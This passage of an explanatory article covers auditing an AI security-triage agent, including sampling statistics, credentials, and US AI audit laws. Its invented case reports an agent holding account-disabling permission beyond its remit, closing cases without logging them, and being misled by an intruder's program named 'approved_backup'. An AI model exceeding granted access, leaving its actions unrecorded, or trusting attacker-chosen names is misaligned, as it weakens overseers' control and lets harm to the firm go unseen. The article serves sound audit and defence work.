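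For the main test, the auditor draws 300 closed cases at random and investigates each from the raw records before opening the agent's report. None is a missed attack, though in nine the agent reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The auditor also examines all 40 closed cases that involve accounts with access to the contract folders. One is a theft that the agent mistook for the nightly backup. This proves that the agent can make this mistake, but the rate of one in 40 can't be applied to the other cases because the auditor picked these 40 for their risk.

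Finally, the auditor tests whether people can override the agent. The analyst on the night shift can reopen a closed case in a minute, but stopping the agent altogether requires the password of a manager who is at home asleep. The policy requires analysts to review 50 closed cases a week, or 650 over 13 weeks. They recorded 640, but half took less than 12 seconds, and analysts reversed only two of the agent's decisions. They may have reversed so few because the agent is almost always right, or because they were not checking the cases properly.

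| Policy requirement | What the auditor found | Result | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can only read logs and close tickets | It could also disable staff accounts | Not met | Remove the permission |
| The SOC keeps a record of every closure | 60 of 10,000 records are missing | Not met | Stop the agent closing cases when it can't write to the log |
| Any analyst can stop the agent at any hour | The night shift could not | Not met | Give every shift the means to stop it |
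| Analysts review 50 closed cases a week | 640 of 650 reviews, half under 12 seconds | Nearly met, but probably ineffective | Plant known errors among the reviewed cases |
| None on missed attacks | None in 300 random cases, one in 40 risky ones | Nothing to test against | Set a limit, and check backup closures against the backup log |

The most serious finding is the theft in the bottom row. The auditor can describe it but can't call it a failure to comply, because the firm never stated how many missed attacks it would accept.

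### Three hundred cases and no missed attack

If a share p of all the closed cases were missed attacks, the chance that n random cases would include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of finding no missed attacks in the sample falls to 5%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives almost the same limit. For 300 cases, as in the earlier sample of unflagged alerts, the limit is about 1%, so 10,000 closures could still include about 100 missed attacks.

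| Random cases re-examined, no missed attack | Upper limit on the miss rate | Missed attacks still possible in 10,000 closures | Hours, at 15 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 25 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 250 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 750 |

The last limit is actually about 8, because 3,000 cases are a large part of the pile. One missed attack among the 300 would have raised the limit to about 1.6%, or 160 attacks.

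The firm may have had far fewer than 100 attacks, which would make the test weaker than it looks. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 alerts came from real attacks and the agent closed all ten as harmless. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 74% of the time, so an agent that missed every attack would usually pass.

An auditor can answer the customer's question more directly by replaying recorded attacks, as some researchers have done to study analysts. If the agent escalates all of 50 replayed attacks, then by the same formula it probably misses fewer than about 6% of attacks like those, though new attacks may be different.

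The 1% limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every missed attack in the sample. At the catch rates from the phishing trial, the maximum of 100 missed attacks rises to about 185 if the auditor reads the agent's report first (54% caught) and about 120 if not (83% caught), so auditors need protection from automation bias as much as analysts do.

Some auditors now use software to test everything instead of a sample. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, Ho, a former member of the US board that oversees company auditors, describes how her current firm checks every transaction in a client's accounts. She sells this service, and her biggest worries about it are invented output and automation bias. At the engineering firm, a program could have compared every closure that the agent explained as a backup with the backup log, and it would probably have found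 the theft. But it would find only the kinds of mistake that someone had thought to look for, and a second AI model that judged all 10,000 cases afresh might miss the same things as the agent.

### Credentials for auditors and for the firms that certify

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers the best-known personal credential, Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists three domains, with AI governance and risk making up 33% of the exam. *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, a course page from the training company Digicomp, lists sampling methods, evidence collection and reporting under another domain, so the exam covers the subject matter of the invented audit fairly well. Candidates have two and a half hours to answer 90 multiple-choice questions, an average of 100 seconds each.

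ISACA requires AAIA candidates to hold an active CISA, its general certificate for information systems auditors, or another advanced auditing certificate, according to its *How to get AAIA certified*. It has since begun accepting six more accounting and audit credentials. Holders must complete 10 hours of AI training each year. AAIA is therefore for experienced auditors who have learned about AI. Candidates do not need to have investigated an intrusion, and the exam has no practical part. Holders renew every three years without another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*.

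ISACA also has a certificate in AI security management, AAISM, which Training Camp's *The Advanced in AI Audit Certification Explained* (2026) compares with AAIA. AAISM suits someone who runs an AI system's security, and that person can't independently audit the same system.

Organisations can also be certified, under ISO/IEC 42001. This is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. Like ISO's other management standards, it leaves the organisation to decide what competence its staff need and to keep evidence that they have it. Certification would show that the engineering firm has a process for reviewing its agent, but not that the agent catches attacks.

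Certifiers also have to be assessed. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, as additional requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such bodies. The topics ISO lists include conflicts of interest, generic and specific technical competence, proof of knowledge and experience, and the use of outside technical experts. A binding annex covers how to calculate audit time, which matters because a certifier competing on price has a reason to send fewer people for fewer days. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, links the competence criteria to the certification market being new.

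### Laws aimed at the companies that build the models

Most of the new American rules on AI audits concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

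The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the method and name the people involved. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

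The auditor mostly tests the developer's own plan. The Act requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The developer chooses the thresholds in that framework, so an auditor could confirm that a company kept every promise it made even if the promises were too weak, like the engineering firm's policy, which set no limit on missed attacks.

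The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires independent audits. Another law firm, Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

California has instead regulated the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The customer's audit of the engineering firm tested only the firm's own policy, so the rule probably wouldn't cover it.

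Registration involves no exam. Auditors submit their certificates, the standards they apply, and the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy of their methods. They must ensure that each audit team collectively has the necessary skills. The state must post a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Citizen Portal reported that, at a hearing on an earlier version of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce called it premature, saying there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. The final law partly addresses this by making auditors' methods public and letting people report misconduct, but customers will still have to judge which methods are good.

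The other law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, these organisations will have to show expertise, credible methods and independence, and the state will convene working groups to identify safety standards. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a new commission write the standards, including an advanced level for systems that go well beyond legal minimums.

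The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

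The power to decide who is qualified is therefore scattered:

| Route | Who decides | What the auditor has to show |
|---|---|---|
| AAIA | ISACA | An audit certificate, a pass in the exam, and yearly training |
| Certifying against ISO/IEC 42001 | Usually a national accreditation body | That it meets ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 |
| Illinois audits | In the first place, the developer that hires the auditor | Demonstrated competence and experience with frontier-safety experts |
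| California's register | The state, which checks no skills by exam | Its certificates, standards and procedures |
| White House accord | The company | No stated qualification |

The engineering firm's customer would learn little from any of the frontier rules. An auditor in Illinois might find that a developer had assessed its model for catastrophic risks exactly as promised, while a security agent built on the same model searched only seven days of logs. The firm or its supplier chose that search period and the agent's permissions, so an auditor has to examine them at the firm. Auditing a SOC tool requires someone who can read tickets, firewall logs and access lists, while auditing a frontier developer requires someone who can judge tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control and will work under heavy secrecy.

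### Finding out why one case went wrong

The customer may also want to know why the agent dismissed the theft as a backup. An audit estimates how often such errors happen and whether controls would catch them. Explaining a single failure is closer to the work of an AI forensics expert, a role that the AI Workforce Consortium calls emerging. The consortium, quoted in Network World, describes this expert as someone who investigates AI systems that have failed, caused harm or come under legal challenge.

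The consortium lists training data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompt histories and logs of the model's outputs as evidence, whereas an ordinary forensic investigation might start with a copy of a laptop's disk. Investigators search this evidence for bias, tampering, poisoned data and manipulation by an attacker. Few people will have all the skills the consortium lists, which include digital forensics, Python, machine learning, legal analysis and electronic discovery (gathering digital records for lawsuits).

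Suppose the intruder in the engineering firm's case had named the copying program "approved_backup". Because a language model may answer differently each time, the investigator gives the same version of the agent the same records 20 times, and the agent closes the case 18 times. When the test is repeated with a neutral program name, the agent closes the case three times. The name then very probably misled the agent, and the remedy is to stop it from trusting names that an outsider can choose. If the agent had closed the case 18 times under either name, the investigator would look for another cause, perhaps the length of the agent's search.

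This works only if the SOC saved what the agent read and the supplier can still run the old version. The consortium notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. An ordinary SOC tool probably isn't classed as high-risk, so a buyer would do better to put logging and access to old versions in the contract.

### Who pays the auditor

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, who has a reason to please it. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the results. But a developer can still replace its auditor the year after a report it dislikes, or keep one it likes indefinitely, because the audit provisions have no rule on rotation. Indian company law makes firms change their financial auditors, and Mint reports that more than 600 will have done so by the 2029 financial year.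 Rotation makes auditors less likely to grow too close to the companies they audit, but each new auditor has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

California's register has stricter rules for individual auditors. They may not examine systems they helped to design or run, which in a SOC would rule out the consultant who set up the agent. They also may not audit a former employer within 12 months of holding a job there with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An early version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law bans them from seeking work there only while they are taking part in the audit.

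Strict rules are harder to apply when few people are qualified, since many of those who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The evidence of a shortage is mostly indirect. The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of more than 50,000 listings by the four largest accounting firms. Almost 7% of their advertisements in 2025 required AI skills, up from less than 2% in 2022, while audit jobs made up just under 3%. A recruiter told the newspaper that finding talent was the main challenge. But few roles combined auditing and AI, and most of those were for product managers and developers who build AI tools for audits, not for people who audit AI systems. The listings are therefore better evidence of competition for the same talent than of how many AI auditors are missing. Illinois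 will need its first auditors in 2028, up to a year before California's register has to open.

### Accountants or security testers

People who favour accounting skills point out that the profession solved a similar problem long ago. At the California hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition argued that business would not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI systems. Accountants know how to define a scope, draw a fair sample, check that records are complete and refuse to sign off, and they can lose their licences. California treats licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards as meeting the register's rules on reports and independence, and it refers complaints about them to the accountancy board.

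In the invented audit, those skills were enough to find the 60 missing log records and the reviews that took 12 seconds, but would not have exposed the theft. An auditor could confirm that the closed case had a ticket, a reason and a matching time of day, and pass it. Security testers are better qualified to catch the theft, because they know how an intruder would use a backup account and can try to fool the agent with a hostile file name. But a successful trick proves only that a hole exists, not how often it matters, and a week without success doesn't prove that there is no hole.

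Teams can combine the two, and financial auditors increasingly do. Deloitte's audit leader in India told Mint that chartered accountants make up 70–75% of a team, and the rest are specialists in technology, data, cybersecurity and other fields. Senior auditors say accountants made up more than 95% a decade ago. The current mix might be about right for a frontier developer's compliance audit, where much of the work is comparing documents with promises, if the specialists include people who can test models.

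For a SOC's triage tool, it is probably the wrong way round. The auditor's conclusions about missed attacks all depend on whether the person rereading the 300 cases can recognize an attack, and AAIA doesn't test that. A customer choosing an auditor could test it cheaply by giving each bidder 20 closed cases, three or four of them real attacks, and comparing their answers.
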